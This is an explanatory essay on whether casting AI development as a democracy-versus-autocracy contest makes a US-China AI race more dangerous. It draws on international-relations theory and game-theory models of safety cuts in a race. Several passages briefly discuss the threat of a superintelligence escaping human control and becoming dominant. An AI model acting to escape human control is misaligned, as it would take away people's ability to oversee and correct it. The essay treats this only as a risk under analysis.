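# Does casting AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy make an AI race more dangerous?

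## The framing and the argument against it

American officials, AI executives and commentators often describe AI development as a contest between democracies and autocracies that the democracies must win. The autocracy they have in mind is nearly always China. Critics of this framing think it makes the world more dangerous because it frightens the rival, gives developers a reason to skimp on safety, and spoils the chance of agreements that would protect both sides. Defenders answer that the rivalry between the United States and China is real and would continue however people described it.

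The stakes depend on how far the technology goes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far beyond them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outdoing people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that estimated timelines have shortened considerably since. In an AI race, each developer or state speeds up because it expects the others to.

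Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. For some years it was unclear whether people who spoke of a race meant ordinary economic competition or something larger. Mateusz's *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, dates the rise of the larger version to 2024 and attributes it mostly to two essays.

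### The case in its defenders' words

One of the two was "Machines of Loving Grace", which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2024. Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a draft from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead by building up its AI quickly and keeping key chips away from its rivals. The lead would give it a stick, "robust military superiority" in the words that Mateusz quotes, and a carrot, a share in the benefits of powerful AI. The coalition would offer those benefits to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. According to Transformer's summary, autocracies would eventually have to choose between becoming democratic to get the benefits and facing a stronger, AI-equipped military.

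The part about chips was already American policy. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The controls work because the best models take enormous computing power to train and run, American companies design the best chips, and China cannot yet make comparable ones in quantity. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

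Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the other essay series, "Situational Awareness", in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He argues that billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two on superintelligence would amount to a lead of decades in weapons. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He thinks the leader in superintelligence could even find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

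Aschenbrenner called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", arguing that a state that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months, and that each side would know this. He wanted a bargain with China, but only once an American victory was clearly coming. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, in exchange for rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons.

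The Trump administration's official AI Action Plan of 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens with the line "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", as quoted by Transformer. That line is blunter than anything in Amodei's essay and, unlike the essay, doesn't mention democracy.

### Three claims that can come apart

The framing bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence at all for the others.

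The race claim is that the United States and China are racing to build the most powerful AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." Testing the claim therefore means looking at what China's government and companies build, buy and plan, rather than at American speeches about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh does see a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

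People on both sides of the debate object to the word "race". Contributors to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, argue that a race has a finish line and AI competition does not, because dangerous capabilities keep accumulating. Anthropic makes the same objection in a paper urging democracies to stay ahead, and prefers to call the competition an ongoing contest for advantage. One can therefore reject the idea of a finish line and still accept most of the framing.

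The dominance claim is that whoever wins the AI race will stay on top. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term in 2014, "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead in technology and other assets large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz points out that the claim combines two propositions. The first is that an AI conferring such an advantage is possible in principle. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that the United States can build one soon enough, from where it stands now, to justify betting on it.

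The historical cases people cite support both sides. Mateusz counters the Gulf War example with the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the far stronger side failed to install or keep the government it wanted. In Iraq, a large technological lead was enough to destroy the army in 1991 but not to control the country's politics after 2003. A decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom defined it, requires something closer to that political control. Superintelligence might make such control possible through mass surveillance or persuasion, but a comparison of tank losses in the Gulf War is not evidence that it would.

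Some analysts also doubt that a lead would last or be decisive. A January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese labs follow closely enough to reach superintelligence soon after American ones, and points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and that others expect spies to erase any lead. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more. How much a lead of several months matters depends on how fast AI would improve once it did most of the research on its own successors. Aschenbrenner thinks that even months could be decisive if that improvement were rapid enough.

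The regime claim is that the winner's political system matters most, and there is a serious argument for it. Rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and those people can refuse. AI could do the work instead. Aschenbrenner imagines a robotic army and police that obey a single leader perfectly, which would end coups and uprisings and could make a dictatorship permanent. He says he does not know what the right values are and wants to keep the institutions that let societies find and correct their mistakes, so his argument does not depend on American values being superior.

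Some replies concern the democracies themselves. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. A critic in the magazine Current Affairs complains that Amodei sorts states into good democracies and bad autocracies while the American government invades other countries. Amodei has since conceded part of this, writing in January 2026 that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported.

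The word "most" is the weaker part of the regime claim. The builder's political system can shape the outcome only if the builder keeps control of what it has built. Rendall and colleagues worry that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become dominant, in which case it would hardly matter whether its makers were democratic. Someone can therefore agree with everything Aschenbrenner writes about the Chinese Communist Party and still reject the regime claim, because they rate the risk of losing control higher.

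Even if all three claims were true, it would not follow that the United States should race. Mateusz points out that the argument also requires an all-out American effort to remain the best available bet after China reacts to it, whether by launching its own effort, by sabotage or, at the extreme, by attacking first. Advocates usually say that China would race anyway, and much of the dispute about the framing is over whether it would.

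### The critics' argument

An early critique of the race framing, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. The risks were corner-cutting on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. The distinction matters because the narrative and the race can each exist without the other. People can use talk of a race to justify dropping safeguards when no rival is racing, and rivals can race without talking about it. Later critics worry most that talk of a race could start one.

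Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that talk of a race reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced goals and the competition between companies for scarce researchers. Others have blurred the distinction between the talk and an actual race. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), for example, argues that the race makes precaution and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". That may well be true, but it leaves open which of the two does the damage.

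By 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh's position had hardened. In a book chapter called "The most dangerous fiction" he argued that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is, in a phrase Rendall and colleagues quote, "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of those actors believe the story and many stand to gain from it through investments or lighter regulation. The danger in his title is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that causes behaviour that makes it true. The American government races because it thinks China is racing, China sees this and starts to race, and the Americans then take this as proof that they were right. An online essay, *Against Aschenbrenner*, makes the same point, calling Aschenbrenner's story "performative" where he took it to be descriptive.

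Put together from these authors, the argument runs in four steps.

1. The framing raises the rival's fear. If American leaders announce that AI will decide who dominates the world and that they intend to be first, leaders in Beijing have reason to treat each American advance as a threat. The result is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so that the other responds in kind. Rendall and colleagues think that China is not obviously racing at present but may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold.

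2. The framing justifies a smaller safety margin, that is, less of the time, testing and restraint that a developer spends on making a system safe when it could be moving faster. It is quicker and easier to build AGI without regard for safety than to build it safely, so anyone who believes that second place means subjugation has a motive to skip steps. Opponents of regulation get a ready argument out of the same belief.

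3. The framing makes cooperation look naive or disloyal. Governments that see each other as mortal enemies share less safety research and keep more secrets, and the secrecy hampers public debate at home as well. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him, Transformer reports, of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

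4. Greater speed, thinner margins and the lack of agreements together raise the risk of a war, or of people losing control of AI altogether.

Rendall and colleagues spend most of their paper on that last step. Besides war and loss of control, they warn that the United States might lose the race, which ought to trouble the framing's supporters in particular. They argue that a race could lead to war mainly because governments would be uncertain about each other's AI capabilities. Inspectors can't count these capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments could each believe that they would win a fight. If one of them thinks the other is about to pull decisively ahead, it has a reason to strike while it still can. A race would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis.

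They acknowledge weaknesses in this argument. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they will not go to war over it. It is also hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over something that looks like harmless research. In support of the argument, they cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States did risk nuclear war, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China and the United States might fight over in any case.

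Whether people lose control of AI depends on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended. Nobody has solved this for systems far more capable than people. A race leaves less time for the work and draws money and staff away from it, and the least careful competitor may settle the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. The physicist Max Tegmark attacks Amodei's strategy on the same ground in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, he calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes it.

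People who take superintelligence seriously mostly agree that a close race would be dangerous, and disagree about the earlier steps of the argument. Aschenbrenner writes that democracies and autocracies locked in a tight race would be "forced to throw any caution by the wayside". Anthropic expects that neck-and-neck competition would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Both conclude that the democracies need a long lead, so that they could use part of it to work on safety. The critics reply that going all out for a long lead leads to a close race.

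The support for those earlier steps is thinner than the number of publications suggests. Rendall and colleagues give one sentence to the claim that the narrative may push China into racing, and they cite a magazine essay for it, Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, in which Grace Werner asserts that the rhetoric "creates a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". They rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh for the narrative's American origins, and the Transformer article is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors and draws on their joint paper. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it does mean that several of its best-known statements are not fully independent of one another.

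The framing also counts as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if its claims were false when first made. If China was already racing when Americans began to say so, the framing could at most make the race faster or more hostile, which would still be a harm, but a smaller and less clear-cut one. Talk cannot make true the claim that superintelligence would confer world dominance, since that depends on the technology. Believing the claim could still do damage, because a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has the same motive to strike first as it would if it were right.

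### The reply, and what would settle it

The main reply is that the rivalry exists regardless and the framing only describes it. The United States and China are the two strongest states in the world, each can hurt the other, and whichever has more AI can expect more wealth and military power. On this view, Beijing would see that AI matters without reading American essays about it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on behalf of Anthropic, said that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence with the United States in technology and wants "run-the-table dominance". Aschenbrenner makes a version of this argument that grants the critics part of their premise. He wrote in 2024 of what would happen "if and when" the party "wakes up to AGI", which implies that it had not yet done so. But he expected the technology itself to alarm the party, as AI began to automate software engineering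 and revenues exploded. If he is right, the United States would gain very little by toning down its rhetoric and would lose its lead by holding back development.

The two accounts lead to different predictions. If the framing itself affects conduct, conduct should change when the words change, even if power and interests stay the same. If the framing only describes the rivalry, conduct should depend on chips, money and the military balance, whatever words are used. Experimenters can test this directly by describing the same scenario to people in different ways. Historical cases provide rougher tests. One is whether a government's conduct changes when it softens or hardens its language without a matching change in its capabilities. Another is whether two states sign arms agreements while still calling each other enemies, which would count against the idea that hostile language prevents cooperation.

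The framing tends to accompany real uses of power, which makes its separate effect hard to judge. Export controls are the clearest case. They took chips away from Chinese companies, which China would presumably have resented however blandly Washington had announced it, so an angry response to the controls is weak evidence about the framing's effect. Slightly better evidence comes from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting there said that the plan, with its opening line about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, reported second-hand, but it does concern the effect of the plan's language, which is the point in dispute.

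It also matters who hears this framing. Reporters at the news site Axios wrote in January 2025 that Joe Biden's senior officials, whatever they said in public, judged every move by whether it kept China from getting to powerful AI first. China's government can react to public language and to what it learns or guesses about private talk. American safety margins depend on what American officials and executives actually believe, including what they say only to each other. The reply that the rivalry exists regardless of the framing is therefore strongest against the claim that American talk frightens China into racing. It is weaker against the claim about safety margins, because two developers facing the same rival might still test their systems for different lengths of time, depending on whether they see second place as a commercial setback or as the end of freedom.

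## Whether ideology or power makes rivals afraid: theories of international relations

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether states fear each other because of their capabilities or because of their political systems. The case against framing AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy depends on political systems and rhetoric having some effect. If only capabilities matter, Washington's talk about democracy cannot add to the fear that American chips and missiles already cause in Beijing.

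### How the security dilemma works

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority stands above states to enforce agreements or stop an attack, so even a government that wants only to keep what it has will arm itself. Most weapons that protect a country can also threaten its neighbours. The neighbours can see the weapons but not the intentions behind them, and even if they trust the present leaders, they cannot be sure of the next ones. They therefore arm too, which the first government takes as a sign of hostility. Everyone ends up less safe than before, although nobody planned an attack.

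One of Jervis's examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large navy, the British foreign secretary complained that it could help the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did intend its fleet for use against Britain, but the British overlooked that their own navy already held German trade and colonies hostage.

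Leaders often miss this because they know that they mean no harm and assume that everyone else knows it too, so they suspect the motives of anyone who objects. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that a country that felt threatened by the new NATO alliance should remember the Bible's remark that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. People who regard a coalition of democracies as obviously benign can easily take a Chinese protest as a sign of guilt too.

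Jervis uses a game called the Stag Hunt to show the role of fear. In an AI version, two governments each choose between restraint and racing. Each government most prefers mutual restraint, then racing alone, then mutual racing, and finally holding back alone. If, purely for illustration, these outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, a government does better to hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If losing would mean the end of the country's political system, the worst outcome might be worth −7 instead of 1. The government would then need to be more than 90% confident in its rival's restraint before holding back, even though neither side has gained a weapon or become more aggressive.

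Jervis writes that a state that is the only one to hold back could, at worst, lose its sovereignty, and that this loss is less severe when the two states have compatible ideologies or a common culture. He concludes that "extreme differences in values and ideologies exacerbate international conflict".

The dominance claim, that whoever wins the AI race will stay on top, can turn the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma by making racing alone worth more than mutual restraint, say 5 rather than 3. In a single round of that game, a government does better by racing whatever it expects its rival to do, so trusting the rival no longer gives it a reason to hold back. The regime claim, that the winner's political system matters most, instead raises the amount of trust that restraint requires.

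### When the dilemma is worst, and where AI falls

Jervis found that the security dilemma is worst under two conditions. One is that attack has the advantage, meaning it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. The other is that offensive and defensive measures look alike, so a state cannot protect itself without seeming to prepare an attack. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives four possible worlds.

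| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| **Offensive and defensive measures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Doubly stable |

No case fits the worst of these worlds exactly, though Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close. Its leaders expected a short war and believed that whoever struck first would win easily. They had already acted on that belief when trenches and machine guns proved it wrong.

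Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attack. Rendall and colleagues collect the reasons for thinking so: AI might help to invent biological weapons, find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Nuclear strategists count such a defence as offensive because a country that could protect its cities could attack without fear of retaliation. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that AI favours attack. He argues that nobody could test a disarming strike before launching it, and that the defender could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements and systems cut off from any network. If he is right, nuclear weapons will continue to make attack pointless, which in Jervis's scheme has the same effect as a strong defence.

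Jervis argues that when wars are quick, a government cannot wait for clear evidence that its rival is building new weapons, because the war might be over before it could catch up. An AI that could improve itself greatly within months would put governments in a similar position even before anyone had built a weapon with it.

The case that offensive and defensive uses of AI look alike is stronger. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, note that the algorithms that optimise supply chains can also coordinate swarms of military drones. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, fighters quickly turned commercial drones into weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut the time for such conversions from months to hours. AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear technology. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about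 a country's tanks and aircraft, but to check an AI model they would probably have to see algorithms, training data and plans for its use. Vaynman and Volpe think governments could restore some of the difference through policy, for instance by making military AI run on distinct hardware. Until they do, AI belongs in the top row of the table, though which column it belongs in is disputed.

What leaders say about AI can matter even if ideology doesn't. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. He advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, and adds that the American government has little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies that attract investment by promising a revolution. So the claim that AGI will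 bring dominance could do harm even if nobody mentioned democracy.

### Spirals and appeasement

Whether firmness calms or provokes a rival depends largely on what the rival wants. Jervis's 1976 book set out two models of how governments get this wrong. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes them as "similar in kind and opposite in substance". In both, a government chooses a policy because it expects the other side to comply, but the policy leads to war. In the spiral model, the government threatens a rival that was only afraid, and the rival arms itself and threatens back. In the deterrence model, the government makes concessions to a rival that wants more, and the rival concludes that it can safely demand more.

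People who have learned to fear one of these mistakes are prone to making the other. Jervis argues that the British treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom fair treatment would satisfy, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Critics of the framing reason from the spiral model, while Chhabra's view of the Chinese Communist Party's ambitions fits the deterrence model. If he is right about those ambitions, the critics' advice is dangerous.

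China's behaviour alone may not show who is right, because hope of gain and fear of loss can lead to the same hostile act. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but no reassurance can provide it, as when two states each feel safe only with the larger army. The plan for a long democratic lead in AI might put the United States and China in this position. If Washington feels safe only when it is well ahead, and Beijing feels safe only when Washington is not, goodwill won't help. Another handout from MIT OpenCourseWare separates spirals driven by misperception from "tragic" ones driven by security competition. Better language might correct a misperception, but it can't resolve a conflict between what each side needs to feel safe.

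### Theories on which ideology and words matter

Mark Haas, a political scientist who has studied great-power relations from the French Revolution onward, thinks leaders judge threats largely by ideological distance, the gap between the principles on which two governments base their rule. The wider the gap, the more likely leaders are to see the other state's intentions as hostile. They also fear subversion, because the success of an opposing system abroad encourages its supporters at home.

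That second fear depends on how secure a government feels. Jervis contrasts Austria and Britain after the Napoleonic Wars. Metternich, Austria's foreign minister, claimed a duty to supervise the politics of smaller states because a revolution abroad might spread to Austria. The British, who faced no such danger, rejected the idea. A Chinese government that censors the press and bans opposition parties presumably feels more as Metternich did than as the British did.

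Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the theory of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Someone with authority declares the threat, an audience accepts it, and the government can then do things that ordinary politics would have blocked. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, the researchers He and Heeks reviewed 62 publications that discuss an "AI cold war", a phrase they trace to a *Wired* article of October 2018, and concluded that the securitisation of AI largely drives the narrative.

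He and Heeks also give reasons for treating AI as a security matter: it has military as well as civilian uses, it is spreading into every industry, and armed forces are investing heavily in it. Securitisation theory doesn't settle whether a threat is real. It is also hard to show that talk of a threat caused measures such as export controls, because officials who already want them have good reason to speak of national security. The theory is most useful for showing whom such talk has to persuade. Americans have to accept the threat before their government can loosen its own rules, whether or not the Chinese are afraid.

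Alexander Wendt, the best-known constructivist in international relations, argues that states learn to be enemies from how they treat each other. He thinks people who met an alien civilisation would wait to see what it did before assuming it meant to attack them. Each side's first gestures shape the other's response, and after enough hostile exchanges both believe their enmity was inevitable. This is close to the critics' self-fulfilling prophecy, except that the gestures include export controls, military exercises and cyberattacks as well as words.

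### Why a contest of political systems might frighten more

In an ordinary power rivalry, a government can lose influence, markets or territory and stay in office. Framing AI as a contest that democracy must win against autocracy implies that the rival's political system perhaps should not survive. Autocrats who lose their system may also lose their freedom or their lives. In the Stag Hunt, this greater loss changes the payoff from 1 to −7.

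A framing based on regime type also leaves the rival no way to satisfy its accuser by behaving better. China would still be an autocracy if it ended its cyberattacks and left Taiwan alone. The American diplomat George Kennan, whom Jervis quotes, said that Western governments came to hate the Soviet leaders for what they did, whereas the Communists hated Western governments for what they were. The framing puts the United States in the position Kennan attributed to the Communists.

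Of the two essays that popularised the framing, Amodei's proposes an entente strategy that would eventually press autocracies to become democratic, whereas Aschenbrenner's offers to leave China's internal affairs alone. Rendall and colleagues nonetheless read Aschenbrenner's plan as assuming that the United States could either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm China and overthrow its government. Aschenbrenner did not propose this, but Chinese leaders might fear it anyway. An American government cannot bind its successors to a promise of non-interference, and once the United States held a decisive strategic advantage, only goodwill would keep it from breaking that promise.

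Chinese leaders may learn nothing new from this framing. They suspected Washington of wanting to end Communist rule long before anyone spoke of AGI, and He and Heeks report that Chinese leaders already condemn American technology restrictions as a product of "cold war mentality". If the party already assumes the worst, the framing can add little to its fear. Some autocrats even find an enemy useful. Jervis argues that Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify his absolute power. These objections weaken the argument but don't refute it, because leaders who are already suspicious can still become more certain. Survey experiments can test whether regime type makes people feel more threatened, but they mostly study ordinary citizens rather than party leaders.

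### The case for power

Structural realism is the theory that rivalry between great powers comes from the distribution of power rather than from ideology or words. Kenneth Waltz founded it in 1979, and John Mearsheimer developed its most pessimistic version in 2001. Like Jervis, they start from the absence of a world government. In their account, every great power can seriously harm the others, and no government can be certain of another's intentions, least of all ten years ahead. Since each wants above all to survive, each watches the others' power and tries not to fall behind, whatever it thinks of their systems of government.

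If China became a democracy tomorrow, it would still have more than a billion people, nuclear weapons, the world's second-largest economy and AI companies not far behind America's. Neither government could know who would win the other's future elections, and Chinese voters might still want Taiwan. If AI seems likely to bring wealth and better weapons, each country would want more of it than the other had. On this view, the two would compete over AI even if both were democracies, and talk of autocracy changes only how they describe the competition.

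Recent history gives realists some support. According to He and Heeks, American policy moved from economic engagement with China towards balancing against it, starting with the "Pivot to Asia" of 2011. In 2017 the National Security Strategy named China a "strategic competitor". The Communist Party ruled China throughout, while China's economy and armed forces grew enormously. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, sees such shifts as part of a general pattern he calls the "Thucydides trap", in which war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace the leading one. Some scholars cited by He and Heeks fault his choice of cases. Xi Jinping's government, in office since 2012, has also been more repressive than its predecessors, so China's politics and power changed in the same years, which makes it harder to tell which of them moved American policy.

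Realists also disagree about what a state should do. Mearsheimer thinks great powers seek as much power as they can get, because only dominance makes a state really safe. Waltz thought that states seeking dominance drive others to combine against them, so sensible states stop once they have enough power to be secure. A follower of Waltz could therefore agree that the rivalry exists regardless of the framing and still think it foolish for the United States to seek a decisive strategic advantage in AI.

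### Cases that trouble each side

Britain and France could each destroy many American cities with nuclear weapons, yet the United States makes no plans to stop them. Wendt argued that 500 British warheads threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. This is hard to explain with a theory in which governments fear each other's capabilities because they cannot know each other's intentions.

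Realists reply that Britain and France are allied with the United States against common enemies and are far too weak to displace it. A case in Jervis's article supports them, in which Britain and France each felt safer after Hitler's rise when the other added weapons. Both had been democracies for decades by then, but Germany had changed. So capability alone does not explain who fears whom, but a shared enemy may explain it as well as a shared political system does.

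A democracy that rivals the United States in power would make a better test, but there have been few. Japan in the 1980s was the closest in technology. Many Americans feared losing their industrial lead, and in 1987 the Reagan administration put punitive tariffs on Japanese electronics in a dispute over computer chips. This suggests that two democracies can have serious disputes over a technology. But Americans did not treat Japanese chip factories as a threat to their national survival. Realists can explain that restraint too, because Japan depended on American troops for its defence.

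Theories based on ideology do not easily explain alliances between opposed regimes. Republican France allied itself with tsarist Russia in the 1890s, the United States and Britain fought beside Stalin, and Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972 to seek Mao Zedong's cooperation against Moscow. The Sino-Soviet split is even harder to explain, because China and the Soviet Union were both Communist, yet they fell out by the early 1960s and fought on their border in 1969. Haas replies that the ideological distance between them had grown as their versions of Communism diverged after Stalin's death. This fits the bitter doctrinal quarrels of the time. But if scholars can find a wide ideological gap between two Communist parties once they have quarrelled, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

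Jervis thought that the root of the Cold War was "a clash of social systems". Realists held instead that the Americans and Soviets were "enemies by position", because each was the only power able to rival the other. Jervis objected that their hostility had partly created the two-sided world, since they mobilised their resources and gathered allies after they had fallen out. Structural theory also implied that mutual security should have been easy for two powers that could each survive a nuclear attack and strike back. It was not, in part because American leaders believed that one retreat would lead to many others. Jervis is only one scholar, but his judgement carries some weight because he did more than almost anyone to explain how states can become enemies without wanting to.

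The most plausible reading of these cases is that power determines which states a government has to worry about, and ideology affects how much it worries. China and the United States are powerful enough that each would be high on the other's list of concerns whatever their ideologies. If so, casting AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy did not create the rivalry, but it could still make it more frightening.

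### If Washington dropped the framing

If American officials and executives stopped describing AI as a contest between political systems but changed nothing else, structural realists would expect almost no effect. The United States and China would keep buying chips and training models, and American companies would cite China's power instead of its political system as their reason for hurrying.

Haas's theory leads to much the same prediction. The ideological distance between two governments would remain even if people stopped mentioning it. Chinese leaders would become less afraid only if the new language convinced them that the US government no longer hoped for the Communist Party's fall.

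In the spiral model, the effect of changing the language depends on whether conduct changes too. Mueller, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, expects actions to matter more than words when the two conflict. He adds that reputations change slowly, because a suspicious audience can nearly always find something that fits its suspicions. If so, friendly language rarely removes the fears that hostile language easily confirms, and dropping the framing would undo less harm than adopting it caused. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can safely show peaceful motives through their actions only when offensive and defensive measures look different and neither has the advantage. Civilian and military AI currently look too much alike for this kind of reassurance.

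Under the deterrence model, softer language would do harm, because a China bent on dominance would see it as weakening resolve and push harder. Defenders of the framing cannot easily combine this warning with the claim that Beijing ignores American rhetoric, since a government that ignores hostile language should ignore softer language too.

Wendt's theory allows for the most change in the rivalry itself, but slowly, and only if Beijing reciprocated and both sides kept it up. Securitisation theory predicts the quickest effect, which would occur inside the United States. Officials who wanted to waive a safety test or block a regulation would have to defend that on ordinary grounds, such as cost or convenience, unless they found another threat to survival to replace China. American safety margins could then widen even if China's behaviour did not change.

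## Game-theory models of how hostility affects safety

Several researchers have built mathematical models of how much safety competitors would give up in an AI race. Most of these models include a number for how bad each competitor would consider the other's victory. Critics think that casting AI as a contest of political systems raises this number, and the models can be used to calculate how raising it would affect safety. The results follow from the modellers' assumptions, so they are not evidence about any real government, but they show what each side of the debate has to assume.

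### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

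A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rival. At e = 0, the team doesn't mind which of them builds safe AI, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case there are two teams, each with a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Neither team knows the other's capability or its own, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is large, one team is usually so far ahead that skipping precautions would not change the result.

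The two teams are in the same position, so suppose they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. One team then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- The cut helps if it turns a narrow defeat into a narrow win, which happens with probability ε/μ. The team then expects s from its own AI instead of s(1 − e) from its rival's. The difference is se, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ.
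- The cut hurts if the team would have won anyway, which is half the time. Its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/2.

Both teams keep cutting safety as long as the gain exceeds the loss. They stop when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(2e). If that formula gives more than 1, s is 1. Either outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

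With μ = 1, both teams take every precaution when enmity is 0.5 or less. At 0.8 the risk of disaster is 37.5%, and at 1 it is 50%. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula for n teams, s = μ/(en), gives the same figures when n is 2.

The number of teams also matters in this model. With five teams and μ = 1, the risk is 60% at an enmity of 0.5 and 80% at an enmity of 1. Going from two teams to five can raise the risk more than a doubling of enmity would. Several American companies are competing to build AGI, and describing China in less hostile terms would not reduce their number.

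Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these disaster risks for two teams with μ = 1:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader has to skimp on safety to stay ahead. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Which of the other two conditions is more dangerous depends on enmity and μ.

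The effect of hostility in the table also depends heavily on what the teams know. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 adds 50 percentage points to the risk of disaster when no team knows any team's strength, 25 when every team knows every team's strength, and only 11 when each team knows only its own. In that last case, about a third of races end in disaster even when enmity is close to zero, because a team that took more care would tend to lose to a weaker, less careful one. Quoting only the first case would therefore exaggerate how much reducing hostility would help.

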